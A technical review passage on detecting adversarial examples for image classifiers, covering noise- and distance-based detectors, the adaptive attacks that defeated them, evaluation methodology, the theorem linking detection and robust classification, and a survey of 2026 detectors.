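Δᵢ = E[zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)],

where η is the noise and E is the average over many samples of it. A positive Δᵢ means that noise helps class i at the expense of the predicted class. Roth and colleagues standardise the statistic with its mean and standard deviation on ordinary images, separately for each pair of classes. They reject the input if any class exceeds its threshold, and the class that exceeds it by the most is their guess at the original label.

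In a linear classifier, Δᵢ would be zero everywhere, because noise that averages to zero doesn't change the average of a linear function. The test therefore depends on the curvature of a deep network's logits. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial examples lie in cone-shaped regions surrounded by the original class, so noise tends to push the logits back towards that class. For ordinary images, noise doesn't push the logits in a consistent direction.

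On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the test detected 99.1% of PGD attacks and rejected 0.2% of ordinary images. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6% of attacks and rejected at most 1.9% of ordinary images.

Closeness to the boundary doesn't explain these results. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Roth and colleagues used DeepFool with a line search to measure the distance to the nearest boundary. PGD examples were slightly further away on average (0.37) than ordinary images (0.27).

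They also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows about the noise and looks for perturbations that work on average across many noisy copies. The WideResNet's detection rate fell to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%, which still looked strong.

### Sensitivity to noise and excess confidence

Tramèr and colleagues explained why that attacker had failed by rearranging the statistic into two parts:

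Δᵢ = s₁ + s₂, with s₁ = E[zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] and s₂ = z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)

The part s₁ is the average lead of class i under noise, and is high when the prediction is sensitive to noise. The part s₂ is the lead of the predicted class without noise, and is high when the network is very confident. This table uses invented numbers to show how the two parts combine.

| Input | s₁ | s₂ | Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
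| Ordinary image | −9 | 10 | 1 |
| Minimum-norm attack | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| PGD | −25 | 40 | 15 |
| PGD that allows for noise | −32 | 40 | 8 |
| Attack that imitates an ordinary image | −9 | 10 | 1 |

A minimum-norm attack stops so close to the boundary that noise easily changes the class, which raises s₁. PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, which raises s₂. An attack that accounts for noise lowers s₁, but the one Roth and colleagues used was still optimized for maximum confidence, so s₂ remained abnormally high.

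To evade the test, an adversarial example needs to be about as sensitive to noise and about as confident as an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore made examples whose logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. They used Roth and colleagues' released code and the same L-infinity budget of 8/255. The test detected 17% of these examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources. When the logits also resembled those of the ordinary image under noise, the classifier misclassified every example and the test detected none, so the test was more likely to reject an ordinary image than an attacked one.

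Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently reached almost the same result with a ResNet-56. The test detected at most 2.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, at every noise strength they tried. They also replaced the thresholds with a small neural network that takes the clean and noisy logits as input, which detected at most 1.6% of the new attacks. Retraining the network on examples of those attacks raised detection to 62.7%, but an attacker who targeted the retrained network reduced it to 1.7%. The network detected 2.9% after repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

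Badly chosen thresholds probably do not explain the failure, because even a learned detector found no lasting difference between the logits of attacked and ordinary images, at least on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

### Requiring closeness as well as resistance to noise

An adversarial example that resists noise usually lies further past the boundary. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to block such examples by rejecting inputs that are too far from the boundary. Ordinary images resist noise, but a gradient-based attack can quickly change their class. The researchers expected that attackers would struggle to imitate both properties at once.

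Their detector makes three measurements and rejects the input if any of them is too high:

- the change in the predicted probabilities after adding Gaussian noise
- the number of PGD steps needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class
- the number of PGD steps needed to reach any other class

A2D, by contrast, rejects inputs that change class in too few steps.

Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-101. The L-infinity budget was 0.1, about 25/255, which often caused visible distortion. Their adaptive attacker tried to fool the classifier and pass all the tests at once. The table shows detection rates for the PGD version of this attack, with each column's thresholds set to give 20% false positives.

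| Attacker's step size | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | All tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

With small steps, the attack did badly on the noise test, and with large steps it did badly on the closeness test. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic conflict between the two tests. The lowest detection rate in their main ImageNet experiments, including those with the Carlini-Wagner loss, was 49%. An earlier detector, Feature Squeezing, caught almost none of the attacks designed against it.

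A detection rate of 49% would still be of limited practical use with a false positive rate of 20%. If 100 out of 10,000 images were attacked, the detector would catch 49 of them and reject 1,980 ordinary images. With a false positive rate of 10%, the worst detection rate was 26.4%. Checking an ordinary image also took about five seconds.

On CIFAR-10, the worst detection rate at 20% false positives was 37.4%. Yu and colleagues say that this dataset doesn't fit their assumptions well. Their CIFAR-10 network could tolerate only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network, and they expected ordinary images to be further from the decision boundary because CIFAR-10's input space has fewer dimensions. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold.

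### How the second defence failed

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the adaptive attack was strong enough. It combined four goals into one quantity, and they suspected that the goal of fooling the classifier outweighed the other three. The attack could therefore have performed poorly because it balanced its goals badly, even if the two tests do not really conflict.

They instead looked at the points between an ordinary image and a version that the network misclassifies with high confidence. A point deep in the wrong class resists noise but is too far from the boundary, while a point right at the boundary is close enough but too sensitive to noise. There was often a point in between that passed both tests. Using these points reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both. They kept to the budgets Yu and colleagues had used.

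The detector also measured distance in a flawed way. Standard PGD for the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it changes colour values by a fixed amount at every step. Yu and colleagues' code used the raw gradient, which they told Tramèr and colleagues was intentional. With the raw gradient, the length of a step depends on the network's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues note that the cross-entropy gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller when a network is confident, but as large as 1 when two classes are almost tied.

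In the linear classifier from the first section, multiplying all the weights by ten reduces the length of the gradient at (1, 1) from 0.6 to about 0.0000001, although the distance to the decision boundary stays the same. The first gradient step becomes nearly six million times shorter, so a detector that measures distance by counting such steps would give a much larger distance.

This probably explains why, in the original experiments on CIFAR-10, the third measurement, the number of steps to any other class, detected none of the adaptive attacks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the network's extreme confidence on ordinary images, which made the step counts for those images very high and so raised the threshold.

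Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD steps. They leave open whether it would then have resisted their attack.

### Why an adversarial example can look ordinary

Tramèr and colleagues point out that both defences relied on a pattern in common attacks, whose examples are usually either abnormally close to the decision boundary or classified with abnormally high confidence. Ordinary images lie between these extremes, and adversarial examples can too.

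The linear classifier shows this clearly. The table starts from the point (1, 1) and uses noise with σ = 0.5.

| Input | Distance moved | Distance from the boundary | Confidence | Class changes under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 0 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 21% |
| Minimal attack | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Attack with a budget of 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.996 | 1.4% |
| Mirror image of the ordinary input | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 21% |

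The last input, at (0.52, 0.36), is the reflection of (1, 1) across the boundary. The classifier gets it wrong, but the input has exactly the same distance, confidence and response to noise as the correctly classified original. No threshold on these measurements, alone or combined, can separate the two.

Deep networks don't have such perfect symmetry, and work by He and colleagues shows that the surroundings of an adversarial example can still look unusual. But on an undefended network, an attacker can move well past the decision boundary and stay within the budget. The median distance to the boundary was 0.09 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked with SuperDeepFool. Twice that distance is 0.18, well within an L2 budget of 0.5.

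Researchers continue to propose noise tests without trying such attacks. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add weak Gaussian noise to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, and reject an image if the network's output changes by an unusual amount. On average, they detected 94.8% of attacks and rejected 3.0% of ordinary images. However, their iterative attacks stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, so the images were probably close to the boundary. They say an adaptive attack on their method is impossible to craft, but they report no attempt to make one, and the results from 2018 to 2020 give good reason to doubt the claim.

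### Pairing a noise test with a robust classifier

An attacker has far fewer options if the classifier is already robust. In the linear example, a move of 0.4 is enough to fool the classifier alone, but reaching the mirror image takes a move of 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 could fool the classifier but not reach the mirror image.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a more general result with the same factor of two. It shows that a detector that works up to a budget of ε can be used to build a classifier that works up to ε/2. Suppose that a classifier with a detector always accepts an ordinary image and never accepts a misclassified input within ε of it. If an attacked input is within ε/2 of that image, a defender could search everything within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts. The original image is one such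 point. Any accepted point is within ε of the original, so the classifier must label it correctly.

This search would take far too long in practice, but it shows what a strong claim about detection implies. The paper gives the example of a CIFAR-10 detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. By this argument, a classifier with similar accuracy at 1.45 would also exist, which would have been a breakthrough. It is much more likely that the attacks used to test the detector were too weak.

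Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the test from "The Odds are Odd" would work on an adversarially trained network. Their attack gives an image the logits of another class, which earlier work had found hard to do on such networks, so it would probably not work there. They also ask whether a better attack exists.

He et al. had already combined region-based classification with adversarial training, but their attack reduced accuracy to 5% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on MNIST. The attack could use perturbations of any size, so these accuracies don't show how the defense would perform under a fixed limit. The perturbation sizes are more informative. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 length was about 0.83 for the minimal attack and 0.89 for the one that got past the vote. Adversarial training had made the attacker's task much harder, and the vote increased the average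 perturbation length by only about 7% more.

On MNIST, the vote lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under FGSM from 94% to 54%. Adversarial training had moved the decision boundary closer in random directions on MNIST, but farther away on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues also used a hypercube size that came from experiments with similar networks, and did not choose a new one for the adversarially trained network.

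Tests without noise give more encouraging evidence. Zhao and colleagues' counter-attack detector did well alongside adversarial training, though the attacker targeted it only indirectly. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a certified detector that rejects every input whose logit margin is too small. This works if the margin can change by only a limited amount per unit of distance, because an attacker with a fixed budget then can't produce a wrong answer with a large margin.

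The guarantee is complete if the limit is valid for the whole network. For standard networks, however, Zhang and colleagues have to estimate the limit around each input, so the guarantee covers only some attacks. On an ordinary VGG16 for CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected all the successful attacks within the budget tested, and the formal guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks.

The detector also rejected many ordinary images because they had small margins too. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of ordinary images on a normally trained VGG16. With adversarial training, this fell to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Rejecting almost a third of ordinary images is too much for most uses, but the improvement shows that a boundary test can work much better when the classifier keeps ordinary images further from the boundary.

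It is still unclear whether a noise test improves a robust classifier. A fair experiment would give the attacker a fixed budget and full knowledge of the test, and compare the classifier with and without the test. It would also count the ordinary images that the test rejects, because a robust classifier could reject the same number using confidence alone.

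## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Many defences based on distance or confidence looked much stronger in their first tests than in later ones, usually because the first attack was badly suited to the defence. A careful evaluation has six steps:

1. State what the attacker knows, and how far the attacker may change an input.
2. Report accuracy on ordinary inputs and, for a detector, the false positive rate.
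3. Run a standard set of attacks on the classifier.
4. Attack the classifier and the detector together.
5. Check whether misleading gradients made the attacks fail.
6. Compare the result with plain adversarial training at the same clean accuracy.

### What the attacker knows

In their 2017 review, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers unaware of the detector, attackers with full knowledge of it, and attackers with limited knowledge. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and how it was trained, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a similar detector and attacks that one, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

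Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

A detector that fails against an oblivious attacker will also fail against attackers who know about it, so this is an easy test to run first. Passing it means little, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving such results to an appendix. They also report that researchers tested almost no defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020.

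But an adaptive attack can still be weak. One sign is that it does hardly better than an oblivious attack. Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each input with other images before classifying it, had 63.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an oblivious attack and about 57% under its designers' adaptive attack. The designers had averaged several adversarial examples, each computed without the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of PGD, accuracy fell to 43.9%, only slightly above the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

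### Accuracy, false positives and standard attacks

AUC alone is not enough to judge a detector, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that reject half of all ordinary images. The defender has to choose one threshold, and should choose it using images that were not used to fit the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a detector that seemed to resist an adaptive attack when its threshold was set on the same images used to fit it. That threshold should have rejected 5% of ordinary images, but it rejected 77% of new ones.

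Robust accuracy with detection combines clean accuracy, false positives and missed attacks into one figure. An image counts as robust if the classifier accepts the original and classifies it correctly, and also rejects or correctly classifies every perturbed version within the budget. When a paper reports only the separate error rates, subtracting them all from 100% gives a lower bound. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had 5% clean error, at most 20% false positives and at most 19% missed attacks, so the bound is 56%. The true figure could be higher, because the same image may count towards more than one kind of error, or much lower, if a better attack exists.

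AutoAttack is the usual choice for the third step. It exposed the weakness of MMA training under L-infinity, which the original PGD tests had missed. If a standard attack is more effective than the attack the designers built for their own defence, their attack needs more work. But AutoAttack targets only the classifier, so it is an oblivious attack on any detector. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be designed for each defence.

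### Attacking the whole defence

Carlini and Wagner attacked one detector, a separate neural network, by merging it with the classifier. They kept the classifier's logits zᵢ for the ordinary classes and added one more class for rejected inputs, with the logit

z_reject = (D + 1) · max zᵢ

Here D is the detector's output, which is positive for inputs it rejects. If the highest ordinary logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 12, so the merged network predicts it. If D is −0.5, the extra class has a logit of 4, and the network predicts an ordinary class instead. (This works as long as the highest ordinary logit is positive.) An ordinary attack that makes the merged network predict one of the original classes, but the wrong one, therefore also gets past the detector.

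The detector had caught 98% of oblivious attacks on handwritten digits, but this attack succeeded every time. Its average L2 perturbation was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for attacks on the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation increased by less than 5%.

The formula keeps the new logit on a similar scale to the others. If that logit varied by several orders of magnitude, no value of the weight c in the Carlini-Wagner attack would work well. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

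Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run the real step when computing the output and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker should average the gradient over many random draws at each step of the attack. ME-Net, for example, discards a random part of each image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. A version with adversarial training kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that used one random draw per step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 draws per step and reduced accuracy to 32%.

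### When an attack objective is a valid test

An attack objective is the quantity an attack tries to maximise. It is a valid test only if a higher value means a more successful attack. Otherwise, even a perfect search for the highest value could end at an input the defence handles correctly.

Suppose an attack succeeds when a wrong class leads by a positive margin a and the detector's score is on the accepting side of its threshold by a positive margin b. The sum of a and b is not a valid objective, because a failed attack can score higher than a successful one. For example, an input with a = 10 and b = −3 scores 7 even though the detector rejects it, while a successful input with a = 1 and b = 1 scores only 2. The smaller of a and b is a valid objective, because it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. It is −3 for the first input and 1 for the second.

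The mistake is easy to miss. Yin and colleagues (2020) proposed asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains one detector for each class. The cat detector, for example, learns to accept ordinary photographs of cats, and the other detectors learn to reject attacked versions of them. At test time, an ordinary classifier chooses a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the input. The design was simple, Yin and colleagues had tested it with an adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their own attack.

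The designers' attack first made the classifier choose a wrong class, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the chosen class matters. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two attacked photographs of a cat, using a threshold of zero.

| Classifier's answer | Dog detector | Truck detector | Attack's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
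| Dog | −2 | 3 | 3 | Rejected |
| Dog | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Accepted |

The attack would select the image in the first row, although only the one in the second row gets past the defence. It can use its whole budget to make a detector classify the image as a truck, even if the defence never uses that detector.

Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time. Their attack raised that class's logit until it exceeded all the others by a small margin, then raised that class's detector score. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each wrong class and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

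Yin and colleagues also proposed a version without a separate classifier. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the input if that score is too low. The original attack again raised the highest score among the wrong classes. That attack can fail even with an unlimited budget, because the correct class's score may rise by the same amount. The corrected attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

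### Checks for gradient masking

An attack with a valid objective can still fail if its gradients point in the wrong direction. The simplest check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker with no limit can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog that the classifier recognises and the detector accepts, so a working attack must reduce robust accuracy to zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

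A finite perturbation budget can be large enough to let an attacker replace an image with one from another class. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST against an adaptive attack with an L2 budget of 8.9. They reported that it missed at most 5% of attacks at a false positive rate of up to 20%. But *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* points out that 8.9 is much more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit, so for most images the attacker could have substituted a different digit.

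Other changes to the attack can reveal the same problem:

| Change to the attack | Result that shows the original attack was too weak |
|---|---|
| More steps and more starting points | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Multiplying or dividing the logits by a constant | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Aiming for each wrong class in turn | Accuracy falls much more than on comparable networks |
| Using examples made on other networks | Some succeed where the direct attack failed |
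| Using an attack that needs no gradients | It succeeds where the gradient attack failed |

No single check is enough to test a defence. GAIRAT held up under 100 steps of PGD but not after Hitaj and colleagues multiplied its logits by 10. Attacks that don't use gradients are often weak, so their failure is poor evidence that a defence works.

Tramèr and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of asymmetrical training to zero at 8/255, so they had to judge whether their attack was good enough. Doubling the number of steps and using ten starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence also had no component likely to mask gradients, and their attack was simple enough that a programming error was unlikely. They therefore believe their figures are close to the true ones, though they can't prove it.

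### Comparing with adversarial training

Asymmetrical training without a separate classifier still had 37% robust accuracy after the stronger attack, but plain adversarial training does better at the same budget without rejecting any inputs. ME-Net combined with adversarial training had 32%, while the same ResNet-18 architecture had more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

When a defence combined with adversarial training does worse than adversarial training alone, the attack used in training was usually too weak. ME-Net's training attack used only one random draw per step, so it probably missed the most damaging examples. In asymmetrical training, the detectors for the wrong classes were trained on attacked images, but the detector for the correct class was trained only on ordinary ones, so nothing trained it to keep its score high under attack.

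A detector should be compared with an adversarially trained classifier at equal clean accuracy, counting the ordinary images it rejects as errors. If a classifier gets 90% of ordinary images right and its detector rejects 5 of those 90 percentage points, the comparison should be with an adversarially trained classifier that has 85% clean accuracy.

### What a claim about detection implies

A detector's robust accuracy is harder to judge than a classifier's because there are few established results to compare it with. Tramèr's 2021 theorem, introduced in the previous section, allows a comparison with the much larger record of results for classifiers. It shows that a detector robust at a budget of ε can be converted into a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. If the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts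 and returns the class predicted for it.

With ε = 8/255, an attacker using half the budget can raise a colour value from 100 to 104 on the scale from 0 to 255. If the detector is robust on the original image and accepts the attacked one, the predicted class is correct, because every colour value is within 8 of its original value.

If the detector rejects it, the search covers values from 100 to 108, which include the original image. The detector accepts the original, so the search always finds an accepted image. It might find a different one, with a value of 108, but that is still only 8 steps from the original, so its predicted class must be correct too. The same argument applies to all the colour values at once, and to any other measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can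 correct half as many.

The theorem also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at 4/255, a defender can build a detector that rejects any input within 4/255 of an input the classifier labels differently. If an attacker changes a pixel value from 100 to 108, the image halfway between the original and the attacked image has a value of 104, which is 4 steps from each. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is within 4/255 of the original. If the classifier labels the attacked image differently from the midpoint, the detector rejects the attacked image. The detector is therefore robust at 8/255, but its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy because it also rejects ordinary images close to the decision boundary.

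A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 is therefore as strong as a claim of 90% for a classifier at 4/255, apart from the computation needed. When *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* appeared, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr made the same comparison for 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows some examples.

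| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical training | CIFAR-10, L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST, L2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
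| "The Odds are Odd" | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The claim for "The Odds are Odd" in the last row was plausible, but an adaptive attack still defeated the detector. This check is useful for finding suspiciously strong claims, but a claim that passes it can still be false.

An implausible claim may still be true. The classifier in the theorem would be far too slow to run, and a slow classifier might in principle be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr thinks this unlikely. The construction needs no extra training data and uses extra computation only when classifying an input. Larger networks and synthetic images have since raised robust accuracy a great deal, but most of the extra computation they require goes into training.

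Results for certified defences, which come with a proof of their robustness, fit the theorem closely. One certified CIFAR-10 classifier had 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the perturbation size was doubled for each, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. With the methods of the time, being able to reject inputs roughly doubled the perturbation size that a defence could withstand.

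### How researchers tested detectors in 2026

Several detectors published in 2026 report near-perfect results, but their tests differ greatly in how much the attacker knows.

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) detects attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Three small networks and a linear classifier take CLIP's internal features as input, and the detector rejects an image only if the networks' average score is high and the linear classifier also flags the image. Under five attacks with an L-infinity budget of 3/255, it caught between 99.48% and 100% of successful attacks, and it raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 ordinary images. If 100 of 10,000 images were attacked, it would raise about three false alarms, compared with 495 for a detector with a 5% false positive rate.

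All five attacks targeted only CLIP's classification, so the results apply to an oblivious attacker, and Wan and Yang limit their conclusions accordingly. An attacker who knows about the detector could fairly easily include it in the attack's objective, because all its scores have usable gradients. If the detection rate were as high against that attacker, the theorem would imply a remarkable result: a classifier that keeps nearly all of CLIP's accuracy at 1.5/255, even though CLIP itself had no training against attacks.

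In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive attacks on detectors for CLIP and similar models. One detector measures the average distance from an image's internal representation to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of ordinary images. Another estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), or how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The attacker subtracted a multiple of the detector's score from the usual attack objective. The table gives some of the AUCs for Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. ALBEF is another model that combines images and text.

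| Detector and model | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Nearest neighbours, ALBEF | 0.998 | 0.514 |
| LID, CLIP with a vision transformer | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| LID, ALBEF, attack on the combined representation | 0.743 | 0.898 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust in this setting. The LID version kept AUCs of 0.84 to 0.95 on COCO, another collection of captioned photographs. But an AUC of 0.514 is hardly better than guessing, and an AUC of 0.316 means that the detector usually rated attacked images as more ordinary than unattacked ones.

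The last row is suspicious for the opposite reason, because an attack designed to avoid detection should not be easier to detect than one that ignores the detector. The attack gave the detector's score the same weight in every test, which may have been a poor choice for some models. The adaptive tests on ALBEF also used smaller batches of ordinary images than the other tests, so some of the change may come from the detector's settings. The high AUCs on COCO come from the same attack, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

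Other work suggests that detectors of this kind offer little protection once the attacker knows about them. Borji studied unusual attacks that change an image beyond recognition without changing the classifier's answer. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, caught all of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. After the attacker added a small penalty on that distance, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to different images, also caught none, so the attacker didn't need to know the detector's exact parameters.

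A defender can make evasion harder by testing many inputs together. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of incoming images with a set of ordinary ones. They measure how widely the images' internal features are spread, and how those features vary when random noise is added to each image. The test raises a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary batches. For the adaptive attack, they added the measure being tested to PGD's objective. The table gives the share of fully attacked CIFAR-10 batches detected at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

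| Images in the batch | Both measures, ordinary PGD | Both measures, adaptive | Spread alone, adaptive | Noise alone, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% | 18.6% | 38.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 76.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.4% | 91.4% |

The spread of the features detected every batch under ordinary PGD but only 18.6% when the attack was designed to evade it, so testing only with an attacker who doesn't know the defence can be misleading. The combination did far better, perhaps because it is hard to imitate ordinary images in both respects, but the attack may also have been too weak. It was designed to keep raising the cross-entropy loss as well as avoid detection, so part of its budget may have gone to making the model more confident in the wrong class than was necessary.

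An attacker can also avoid detection by sending fewer attacked images. Zhou and colleagues detected only 35% of batches in which 10 of the 50 images were attacked, even when the attack was ordinary PGD. An alarm also doesn't identify which images were attacked, so a system still needs another way to deal with the batch. Tramèr's theorem concerns decisions about single inputs, so it can't be used to judge whether results for batches are plausible.

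Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran the most demanding of these tests in *Learning to Verify*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on adversarial examples made to fool both networks. The detector rejects an input if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's chosen class. They attacked this detector and four others directly, including each detector's score in the objective of the attack against it, and counted how many successful attacks each detector accepted. The table shows four of the five detectors, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of about 5%. STL-10 is a dataset of somewhat larger photographs.

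| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Classifier's internal activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

A confidence threshold on an ordinary network was therefore almost useless against an attacker who knew about it. The verifier did much better because it was trained on attacks against itself. Without that training, it accepted 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used patterns in the classifier's activations, which they call signatures, to make the training examples harder to recognise, but a verifier trained without signatures accepted fewer attacks (51.1% on CIFAR-10).

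The verifier trained only on L-infinity attacks, and it accepted about 95% of L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but only 37.6% on STL-10. STL-10 images are larger, so a perturbation of the same L2 length is spread over more pixels, which may explain the difference. The L2 budget was 3, six times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so these results don't show how the verifier would do at 0.5.

The paper does not compare its defence with plain adversarial training. Its classifier gets 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, and its verifier stops about 43% of successful attacks, so robust accuracy with detection is roughly 40%, before subtracting the ordinary images that the verifier rejects. In tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. The paper's defence has higher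 clean accuracy, about 88% after rejections, but lower robust accuracy. The 40% figure is probably an overestimate, because the attack targeted only one wrong class per image.

The verifier is itself an adversarially trained classifier with 85.7% clean accuracy. Testing it alone, without rejection, would show how much the detector adds.
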